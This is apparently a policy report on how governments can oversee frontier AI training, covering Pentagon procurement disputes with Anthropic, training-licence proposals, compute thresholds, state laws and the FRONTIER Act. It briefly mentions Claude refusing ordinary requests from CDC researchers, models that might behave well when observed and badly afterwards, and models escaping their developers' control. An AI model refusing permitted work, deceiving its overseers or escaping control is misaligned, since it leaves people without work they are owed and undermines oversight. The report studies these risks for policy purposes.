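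The appeals court in Washington reached a different result under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It had declined in April to suspend the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the 2018 act refers to "any person" where the first statute says "adversary". The majority concluded that a supplier could be a risk without meaning harm. The dissenting judge thought the 2018 act also required malice.

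The courts also read some of the same events differently. Claude had refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The Washington majority counted the refusals as evidence that Claude might fail during a military operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority also rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

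The most important part of the September ruling for oversight of training concerns how Anthropic makes Claude. The majority accepted that the company could not interfere with a model after delivery, but still found a risk because the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude might stop it from doing something the Pentagon considered authorised. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. Purchasing power can therefore influence training, but here the Pentagon used it against a developer's safeguards.

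The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Anthropic's products out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not bar them from the rest of the government. Steptoe noted in October that the Pentagon had still not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree.

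There is a reasonable case for the Pentagon's underlying position. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that an important military supplier creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A buyer is entitled to insist on a product it can rely on. That argument supports choosing another supplier much more strongly than it supports the boycott. Anthropic had offered to help with a change of supplier, and Lin's ruling allows one.

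A future government could try to use the 2018 act for safety by excluding developers that refuse an audit of their training. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* suggests the ruling may let agencies use the act against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with what the government needs. But the act is about risks to what the government buys. An agency could probably argue that poor security around Claude's weights endangered a system running on Claude. It would have a harder time making that case about an unreleased model it had no plans to use.

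### Rules on what a purchased model writes

Federal purchasing rules also cover models' answers. Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed in July 2025, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles: truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write both principles into their contracts. A supplier that breaks them and fails to correct the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

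These rules may influence post-training, but a developer can make a separate version for the government, as Anthropic already does, and train its other models as it likes. The order does not require anyone to report a training run, protect the weights or test for dangerous abilities, but an agency could add these duties to the same contracts.

### Turning the money down

A company will accept a condition if the benefit attached to it is worth more than the cost of complying. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. Suppose Actor C makes $50 million a year from its defence contract, and the ministry begins to demand approval of every training run. If C expects this to delay its next model by a month and lose it $200 million in sales, it will give up the contract. A company with slower plans, or one that already does most of what the ministry wants, would lose less and might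 stay. Such conditions therefore tend to drive away the developers in the greatest hurry, whose training an overseer may have the most reason to examine.

Anthropic, however, refused because it was trying to keep its safeguards. Companies decline whatever conflicts with their plans or principles, so they may reject a condition for being too lax as well as for being too strict.

A government can try to make refusal more expensive. According to evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reinstating the measures would cut Anthropic's 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of its agreement. Facing a loss that large, few companies would refuse. But a condition backed by such a penalty works much like a law that no legislature has passed, and the courts are still deciding how far the government may go.

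The government's own needs also weaken its threats. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Yet by April, the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly starting to use Anthropic's Mythos, and the White House was discussing further collaboration. An agency that badly wants the best model has little leverage to insist on conditions, whatever those conditions are.

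### Where the five actors fall

The table sorts the five imaginary developers under two definitions of public money. The narrow definition covers grants and the budgets of public laboratories. The wide one also covers contracts, computing time, land, loans and shares.

| Actor | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
|---|---|---|
| A: university group | Covered | Covered |
| B: company with private capital only | Not covered | Not covered, unless it builds on public land, uses public computers, borrows from the state or gains a public shareholder |
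| C: company with a defence contract | Not covered | Covered, but for all its training only if the condition applies to the whole company |
| D: government laboratory | Covered | Covered |
| E: foreign company that publishes its weights | Not covered | Not covered, unless it wants the government's business |

D is awkward because the state would be setting conditions for itself. With E, a government can refuse to buy the models, but anyone else in the country can still download them.

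Under the wide definition, B and C are classified differently only because C has a contract, and C can change its classification to match B's by letting that contract lapse.

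## How a licence to train would work

Actor B, the imaginary company with only private capital, can escape every condition on public money by not applying for it. Under a licensing law, B would have to persuade a regulator to allow its next large training run, whoever was paying for it.

American developers do not need a licence to train AI models today, so the details here come from proposals and from industries that already require licences, mainly medicines and aircraft. The fullest plan is *Certified Safe* (2024), which adapts the process the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft designs.

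### The parts of a licensing law

A licensing law forbids an activity until certain conditions are met. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid version of a common drug for strep throat after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress passed a law requiring companies to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

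The prohibition needs a trigger, an event that requires a company to apply for a licence. For medicines the trigger is marketing. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, points out that AI has no equally clear trigger. Many companies build AI systems only for their own use, and it is hard to say whether they have entered the AI market. A licence to train avoids this problem because its trigger is the start of a training run, normally one above a compute threshold. *Certified Safe* sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. Developers choose the amount of compute before they begin, so they can report it in advance.

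The company then applies and submits its evidence. The law has to specify how strong that evidence must be, who decides and by when, and what happens if the regulator is late. The 1938 drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject a drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 and added a requirement for clinical trials. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed that a federal agency should test frontier models before release, but that developers could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, concludes that such a requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up. If a training licence had the same rule, a company would only have to wait for the deadline to pass whenever the regulator was too short of staff to meet it.

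Permission usually comes with conditions. Under *Certified Safe*, the licence would specify the data centres the developer may use, the total compute, the timetable, and the safety and security measures. Inspectors would check during the training run that the developer was meeting these conditions.

Finally, the regulator needs the power to suspend or withdraw its permission. It could pause a training run, or order a company to take a released model off the market. The FAA used such a power in 2024, when it grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX planes until they had been inspected.

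### Licensing a developer, a run, a model or a release

The table shows what licences at different stages would mean for B. The last three rows show lighter rules, which are not licences because B would not need anyone's approval.

| Rule | What B has to do | What B can do without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Licence for the developer | Show that its security, staff and procedures are good enough, and show it again at renewal | Start any run that its licence allows |
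| Licence for the training run | Get approval for each large run | Start runs below the threshold |
| Licence for the finished model | Show that the model is safe enough for a planned use, which may include use inside the company | Train the model |
| Licence for release | Get approval before giving outsiders access | Train the model and use it internally |
| Registration | Tell the authority who it is and what it does | Train, use and release |
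| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and test results | Train, use and release |
| Blocking after the fact | Stop if an agency or court orders it to | Train, use and release until the order comes |

Licensing the developer takes the regulator the least effort, since it examines B every few years rather than before each training run. But B might get its licence for modest work and then attempt something far more dangerous. Requiring approval for each run would catch this, and is realistic only because so few companies train at the frontier.

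A licence and a blocking power differ in practice when the evidence is unclear. B has to wait under a licence because it carries the burden of proof, but it can go ahead under a blocking power because the government carries that burden.

Registration and disclosure are much lighter requirements than a licence, and American states have mostly chosen disclosure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the laws and bills in California, New York, Illinois and elsewhere mainly require developers to write and publish safety frameworks. But light rules can become stricter. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that China turned a registration process into a licensing regime that now gives its government a veto over which AI products people can use.

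### Which proposals require permission to train

*Certified Safe* would require every developer, whether or not it takes public money, to get one approval before a training run above the threshold and another before deployment. The regulator could start by approving only deployment, then add approval of training once models become more tempting to steal.

Anderljung and colleagues were more tentative in 2023, suggesting that a licence for development might be a useful addition to what they saw as the more familiar kind, a licence for wide deployment. They were thinking of theft, internal use, and the possibility that a developer might never release a model but use it to make inventions and sell them. They would have reserved licences for the riskiest activities, where other kinds of regulation looked inadequate, and they feared that licensing the systems of 2023 would be excessive.

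That September two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, published an outline for a law that would license developers. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing before deployment, governing its data and reporting incidents. The regulator could audit applicants. A company like B would therefore need permission to operate, but the outline did not require separate approval for each training run.

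Two years later the senators proposed a less demanding bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Developers would have to take part and, if asked, hand over code, training data and weights. The threshold is again 10^26 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

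Nobody would need permission to train under this bill, although a company's duties could begin when it took steps to start a run. The ban on deployment would not cover internal use, because the bill defines deployment as giving access to outsiders. A developer that cooperated could release a model even if it had done alarmingly badly on the tests. The bill is better understood as a way of gathering evidence for a stricter law, since the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a post from a research institute that works on extinction risk from AI, welcomes the bill in similar terms, as an institutional foundation.

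The companies' own proposals have also come to focus on oversight at release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in 2023 that the company supported licensing requirements, but under OpenAI's 2026 proposal the testing agency cannot block a release.

Anthropic has moved from supporting transparency laws to supporting a government power to block models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, takes the FAA as a model and wants the government to be able to block or reverse the release of models that fail to meet high safety standards. Under Anthropic's more detailed *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), large developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. They would publish a risk report every six months, with attention to unusually risky models they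 use internally, and protect their training systems from theft. Outside evaluators would check their work. If a developer skipped a required report, or if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models.

The comparison with aviation is loose. An aircraft maker has to get its design approved before it can sell the aircraft. Under Anthropic's framework, a developer could train and release a model without approval, and the agency would step in only after one of the listed violations.

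A draft bill that Anthropic has shown to members of Congress is narrower still. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which relies on a Politico report, the government could block a model's release or use only if there were a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. to halt the model. No other agency could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident that leading developers have disclosed has caused harm on that scale.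 Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the Frontier Act, the rival bill in the House.

*Check Before Launch*, from the centrist think tank Third Way, goes further than either company. It would require the government to vet the most powerful models and would bar the sale of any that failed. This is a true licence, but it again covers release rather than training.

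### Actor B applies to start a run

Suppose the proposal in *Certified Safe* became law and B wanted to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations. B would apply to a board of independent machine-learning experts and senior officials, and its application would have five parts.

Three of them are fairly easy. B describes the model's design, its training data and how it plans to deploy the model. It sets out a timetable with the number of operations for each stage of training. It names the data centres it will use and shows how it protects them. The evidence on security is the best in the application, because the buildings, staff and access controls already exist. Inspectors can visit, and hired hackers can try to break in.

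The fourth part covers safety measures during the run. B will save copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, and test them for dangerous abilities. Its precautions must still work if the model turns out somewhat more capable than B expects.

The fifth part is a forecast of what the model will be able to do at each checkpoint, with a range for each estimate. B can base this on scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more compute. Suppose each doubling of compute in B's small test runs cut the avoidable part of the model's text-prediction error by 10%. The planned run uses 32 times as much compute as the largest test, which is five doublings. B therefore expects the avoidable error to fall to 0.9^5, or about 59%, of its level in that test.

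This kind of forecast can be quite accurate, but it covers only the model's errors in predicting text, and the board wants to know whether the model could plan an attack on a power grid. To estimate that, B can look at how earlier models' errors related to their scores on hacking tests and extend the pattern to the new model. *Certified Safe* concedes that such methods may miss abilities that emerge suddenly.

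B has no way of knowing whether people will discover new ways of using the model after training. When researchers found that asking models to reason step by step improved their answers, every sufficiently capable model became better almost immediately. B also can't test whether the model will behave well under observation and badly afterwards, because the model doesn't exist yet.

Suppose the board approves the run. B forecast that the model would solve 20% to 30% of a set of hacking tasks a third of the way through training, but it solves 60%. B has to revise its later forecasts. The board can demand stronger security, and it can stop the run if it would not have approved the revised forecasts. This gives B a reason to forecast honestly, because guessing too high means paying for security it doesn't need, and guessing too low risks a pause.

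A weakness of this arrangement is that the board may accept wide ranges for very novel models, which it has most reason to worry about. If B had written "10% to 70%", the result would have fallen inside its forecast and triggered no revision.

Another difficulty is that post-training is becoming more important, and developers can keep refining a model for months. *Certified Safe* counts the compute used for this towards the threshold, but the regulator would still have to decide when a series of refinements amounts to a new run that needs its own approval.

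### Deciding what is safe enough

One FAA rule requires an aircraft with two engines to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a certain point after take-off. Engineers can measure this gradient. The FAA compiles a list of such requirements for each new design, and an aircraft that meets all of them is safe enough to fly passengers.

*Certified Safe* calls for a similar list for each AI model before deployment. Each requirement should be as specific as possible, tests should be able to show that it is met, and the list should cover every serious danger. The plan acknowledges that these aims conflict. A list of exact test scores may leave out the danger that matters and still look reassuring. The science needed for such tests is also immature. In June 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology found no agreed way to measure loss of control, or even a model's ability to help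 with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, reached a similar conclusion with Carson Ezell in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments combined with a licence that depends on the results. They think a simple version would suit frontier AI poorly. The product is hard to define, because other companies can build a model into thousands of different products, whereas a pill is the same in every pharmacy. Nobody knows enough about the possible harms to estimate their probabilities, either. They do not rule out approval regulation later, and suggest that regulators could first learn from lighter rules and better tests.

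Nobody can supply strong proof before a training run that it will be safe, which is a serious problem for any licence that depends on proof of safety. Insisting on strong proof would turn the licence into a ban, and accepting weak proof would make it a formality. Any standard in between would depend on the regulator's discretion, which companies cannot predict.

One reply is to approve the run in stages. The board then decides only whether B can safely continue to the next checkpoint, given the results from the last one and how well B is guarding the weights. This is much easier than deciding in advance whether the finished model will be safe. The method works well for abilities that grow gradually and show up in tests, and less well for those that appear suddenly or that a model conceals.

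Another reply is to license security and competence instead of outcomes. Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a development licence could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new run. A regulator could check all of this now. But B could do everything on the list and still produce a dangerous model, so the licence would show only that B was a careful developer.

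*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes starting with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe and secure, and having regulators watch closely how developers apply them. Detailed rules would follow as knowledge improved. The paper assumes that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing rules for it, which is plausible. But it also assumes that regulators have little expertise and limited access to information, and a regulator in that position might struggle to refuse an application on the basis of a broad principle.

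Amodei argues that binding rules would have been premature in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos Preview have since made those risks concrete. This is a good argument for controls on release, when there is a model to test, but a weaker one for a licence to train, which is meant to catch dangers that have not yet taken a definite form.

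On the present evidence, a regulator could run a licensing scheme that tests developers' security and competence and requires them to stop at checkpoints, but not one that requires proof, before training, that the model will be safe.

### Who could impose a licence in the United States

The president probably could not impose a training licence alone. Lawfare, a legal publication, discussed in May 2026 why the executive branch lacks clear authority even to require vetting before deployment, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* says the authority must come from Congress. An executive order of 2 June set up voluntary evaluations and expressly ruled out using them as a basis for compulsory licensing of development or release.

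Ten days later the Commerce Department took another route and applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to the Center for American Progress. LawAI explains that the order on Fable 5 prohibited access by foreign nationals, which in practice meant withdrawing the model from the public. The model stayed unavailable for nearly three weeks. However, export law is a poor basis for a licence to train, because a company can complete a training run without sending anything abroad or showing the model to outsiders.

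Congress could pass a licensing law, but it would have to word it carefully. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide questions of vast economic and political significance. In 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. The AI Now Institute advises Congress to state expressly that the agency may interpret the law's unclear terms and settle its major questions. A court could still decide that Congress had given away too much of its own power. The law therefore has to be precise enough to satisfy the courts but flexible enough to still work after a few years of new training methods.

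### The objection that a licence restrains speech

People use models to write, argue and publish, so opponents of licensing say that a government that decides which models may exist is indirectly deciding what people may say. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops expression before it happens.

The strength of this argument depends on what the government licenses. According to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, algorithms probably count as protected speech, weights probably do not, and limits on release may be a prior restraint. Licences for release are therefore the most open to legal challenge, especially when the developer wants to publish. A training run is a long calculation inside a data centre and communicates nothing to the public. Licence conditions that require locks, passwords and tests of checkpoints for hacking ability have nothing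 to do with opinions.

Some licence conditions would require the regulator to judge what a model says. The requirements described in *Certified Safe*, for example, include limits on bias and misinformation. The federal government already makes ideological neutrality a condition of buying language models, and a licensing law that covered such matters could extend that condition to every frontier developer, including those that don't sell to the government.

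The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, expects officials to use pre-approval to punish companies they dislike. The James Madison Institute fears subtler pressure, in which a developer makes concessions on speech because it needs the government's approval to earn revenue. Both fears are plausible, since in August 2026 a federal judge found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. But that happened without a licensing law, so the lack of one does not protect companies either. In another article on the June export controls, the Cato Institute complains that nobody has a clear, public standard for which models are too dangerous to release. It calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but concedes that such a process has to decide on technical grounds.

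Replacing licences with disclosure rules would not remove the constitutional problem, because disclosure rules can also raise free-speech questions. Social media companies have challenged a Texas law that makes them explain how they moderate posts, and the AI Now Institute warns that a broad win for the companies could limit what lawmakers may require AI developers to publish.

Anthropic's framework offers several protections against political abuse. The agency could act only on listed violations, would have to treat equally capable models alike, and would face quick review in court. The strongest protection would require the agency to go to court for any remedy. The October draft adopts this, so only a judge could stop a model. That works fairly well for a finished model, because the government can bring test results to court. Before a training run it would have no results, and it could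 hardly prove that a model that did not yet exist posed an imminent risk. A legislature that wants to regulate training has to put the burden of proof on the developer, and rely on narrow conditions and prompt appeals to prevent the regulator from abusing its power.

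## Which developers a general law covers: thresholds and exemptions

A law that applies regardless of who pays for the training still has to define which developers it covers. Lawmakers therefore set thresholds and often add exemptions, and both leave gaps. California, New York, Illinois, the European Union and China all have rules that cover privately funded developers. The American and European rules impose duties without requiring a licence to train, but a licensing law would also have to define which developers it covers.

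### Compute, money or capability

Most frontier AI laws look first at training compute to determine which developers they cover. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and CSIS finds that most state bills still use it as their reference point. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that compute is a poor proxy for danger. No research shows that models become especially likely to cause a catastrophe at 10^26 operations. Supporters of an early California bill, SB 1047, defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

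Compute is also hard to count. A company may use one model to write training data for another, and legislators have to decide whether the compute used to write the data counts towards the second model. Runs often fail and restart from an earlier checkpoint, so legislators also have to decide whether to count the compute lost. If a model goes on learning after release, its training has no clear end. Ball and Ramakrishnan think legislators could settle these questions, but states might settle them differently, and companies would have a reason to keep their models just below the threshold.

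The link between training compute and ability has weakened too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons before answering and does better on many tasks when it reasons for longer. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold.

Outsiders often don't know which models are above the threshold. Using Epoch AI's estimates, CSIS counted three models above 10^26 operations in May 2026 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. Sieker's policy brief had counted 36 above 10^25 seven months earlier, so the totals depend heavily on whose estimates are used. A regulator that could demand developers' own records could more easily tell which models are above the threshold.

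Some bills set their thresholds in dollars instead. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026, would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, if the operator offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. As chips get cheaper, a training run with the same number of operations eventually costs less than $100 million and falls below the threshold. This spares small developers, but it also means the law eventually stops covering models of a given ability.

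Revenue is a reasonable guide to how widely people use a product and whether its maker can afford compliance staff, but not to what an unreleased model can do. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the sponsors introduced the kill switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing, so it would probably not have covered the break-in, which began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

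A capability threshold would be the most direct kind, since it would apply to any model that could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. But it would raise the same forecasting and testing problems as a training licence. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would discourage developers from looking for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring new duties.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

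Ball and Ramakrishnan propose deciding whom the law covers by the characteristics of the company. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. A law written this way can impose duties on everything risky a covered company does, including activities that have little to do with any particular model.

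They compare banks with drug companies. A pill that has left the factory does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail, so American law largely regulates the bank itself. Frontier developers are more like banks in this respect. They change their models constantly, must watch for new attacks, and may use one model to build or monitor another.

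A company-based law handles several dangers that a model-by-model rule handles badly. A spy could steal a valuable training method without touching any weights. An employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. A developer could run hundreds of small models together as one system, with each model below the compute threshold. A company-based law also avoids the question of when a modified model counts as a new one, because the company can report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or deploying.

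One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that labour, banking and bankruptcy law already have ways to treat nominally separate companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few leading firms. Their reply is convincing for subsidiaries, but less so for independent companies that train a model together.

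Ball and Ramakrishnan find another objection more worrying. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law that covers only the biggest spenders will miss many of the developers that matter. They say they have no very good answer for those developers, but they still think the leading companies would need special oversight, because new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first.

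A company-based rule can impose light duties or very heavy ones. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed federal charters for AI companies, renewable every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Such a charter would amount to a licence for the developer. A threshold based on company value would also cover a laboratory that had attracted investors but had nothing to sell.

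### Laws that already cover private developers

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws use revenue only to pick out "large" developers, who have extra duties. In California, these are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and they must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must still publish a report when they release a model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents.

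New York's RAISE Act ended up with much the same thresholds and duties. It also requires large developers to register with the state by keeping an up-to-date filing on their ownership and business, though they don't need a licence. The Act sets up an oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 has a similar filing requirement and adds annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state.

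The EU AI Act covers many more models. According to CSIS, developers of general-purpose models trained with 10^23 operations or more have basic duties on documentation and copyright. At 10^25 operations, they must also evaluate their models, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. A developer that trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations therefore has all these duties if it sells the model in Europe, but none under the three American state laws.

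The EU can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk, which brings the same duties. An earlier version of California's SB 53 had a weaker provision. The attorney general could have reported to the legislature that smaller developers had become dangerous, but covering them would have required a new law. The legislature dropped this provision. Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 partly because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered. That objection applies equally to SB 53, which he signed a year later.

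China's rules cover both companies and public institutions and do not depend on compute. Under measures from 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government. The measures exempt organisations that develop models without offering them to the public in mainland China. Separate rules on research ethics, also from 2023, come closer to overseeing training. Organisations working in ethically sensitive fields need an ethics committee, and developing a model that can sway public opinion requires the committee's approval and then a review by outside experts. This is closer to a licence to train than anything in the American or European laws, although the developer's own committee decides first.

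### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) would be the first general American law on frontier training. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It combines the two approaches by using a compute threshold to decide who is a frontier developer and company-based tests to sort developers into tiers. Each higher tier adds duties to those of the tiers below.

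| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing a model; report serious incidents within 72 hours; obey emergency orders |
| Large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an outside audit every year; register; report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months |
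| Very large frontier developer | A frontier developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over the past 36 months | Hire an independent verification organisation |

The count of operations includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but the bill does not mention synthetic data or failed runs. Developers qualify based on the compute used for a single model, so a company that spent $12 billion on swarms of small models, each below 10^26 operations, would not be a frontier developer.

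Under the bill, large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. The statement covers only the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts. Officials have no grounds under the bill for refusing it, so filing is not the same as getting a licence. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $10,000 a day.

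An independent verification organisation is a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses. It would have access to a very large developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report at least every six months on both internal use and releases. It would judge whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk that remains. This standard is looser than a fixed limit on risk, because a very useful model could meet it despite a considerable chance of disaster.

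If the assessor recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the assessor then gives an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill does not require the developer to make the corrections, though later regulations might. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm would have to involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and needs only a preliminary determination.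 A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days, renewable with a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the government must justify the order, but courts generally cannot review a provisional order until a final one follows.

These orders apply to frontier developers in all three tiers and could stop a training run already under way. Violating one could cost $10 million a day, and deliberate violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The penalty for breaking most of the bill's other rules is up to $1 million a day.

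The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. This could reduce some companies' duties. For example, a developer with $600 million in annual revenue that had spent $400 million on AI over three years would count as large under California's law but fall in the lowest federal tier.

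LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would leave stronger state laws in force and let officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still not public.

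### A laboratory with $2 billion and few customers

Suppose a laboratory has spent $2 billion of its investors' money on AI development in the past 36 months and has trained a model using 3 × 10^26 operations. It has sold only $45 million of services in that time, because it wants to build something much more capable before it looks for customers.

The laboratory has spent twice the threshold for a large frontier developer, but the U.S. House of Representatives bill also requires revenue above $50 million, so the laboratory stays in the lowest tier. If someone steals the weights or the model escapes control, the laboratory has to report it, and the secretary can order it to stop. It does not have to write a safety framework, hire an auditor, register or report on internal use. If it releases nothing and no serious incident occurs, it may never have to tell the government anything.

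If the laboratory then sells another $10 million of services, it becomes a large frontier developer, although its model is no more dangerous than before. Assuming the law has been in force for some time, the laboratory has 90 days to register and publish a framework.

In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, says it spares start-ups by tying coverage to substantial spending on research and development. The spending test alone does this well enough, since a company that has spent $2 billion can afford an auditor. Adding a revenue test creates a gap that includes some of the developers outsiders know least about. An earlier draft from June was worse because, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, it required revenue above $50 million even for the lowest tier, so the laboratory would have had no duties as a frontier developer.

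Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample trigger has no revenue test, but it is based on spending in a single calendar year. If the laboratory spent its $2 billion evenly over three years, at about $667 million a year, it would never cross their $1 billion line. If it spent $300 million, then $600 million, then $1.1 billion, it would cross the line in the third year. A test of spending over 36 months, with no revenue requirement, would cover the laboratory in both cases.

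The FRONTIER Act counts a developer's revenue and spending together with those of its affiliates, which should prevent a rich company from avoiding the thresholds by putting its laboratory in a subsidiary. But the bill defines an affiliate only by control "through an intermediary". Read literally, this definition excludes a laboratory that its parent company owns directly. This is probably a drafting mistake, and it would be easy to fix.

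### When training gets cheaper

Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute required for a given performance in language modelling had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate predates the widespread use of reasoning models, so the current rate may differ.

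If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves every 8 months, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 after about 27 months (8 × log2(10)). With a halving time of 5 months, this would take about 17 months, and with 14 months, about 47. By then, a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations would miss models as capable as those it was written to cover.

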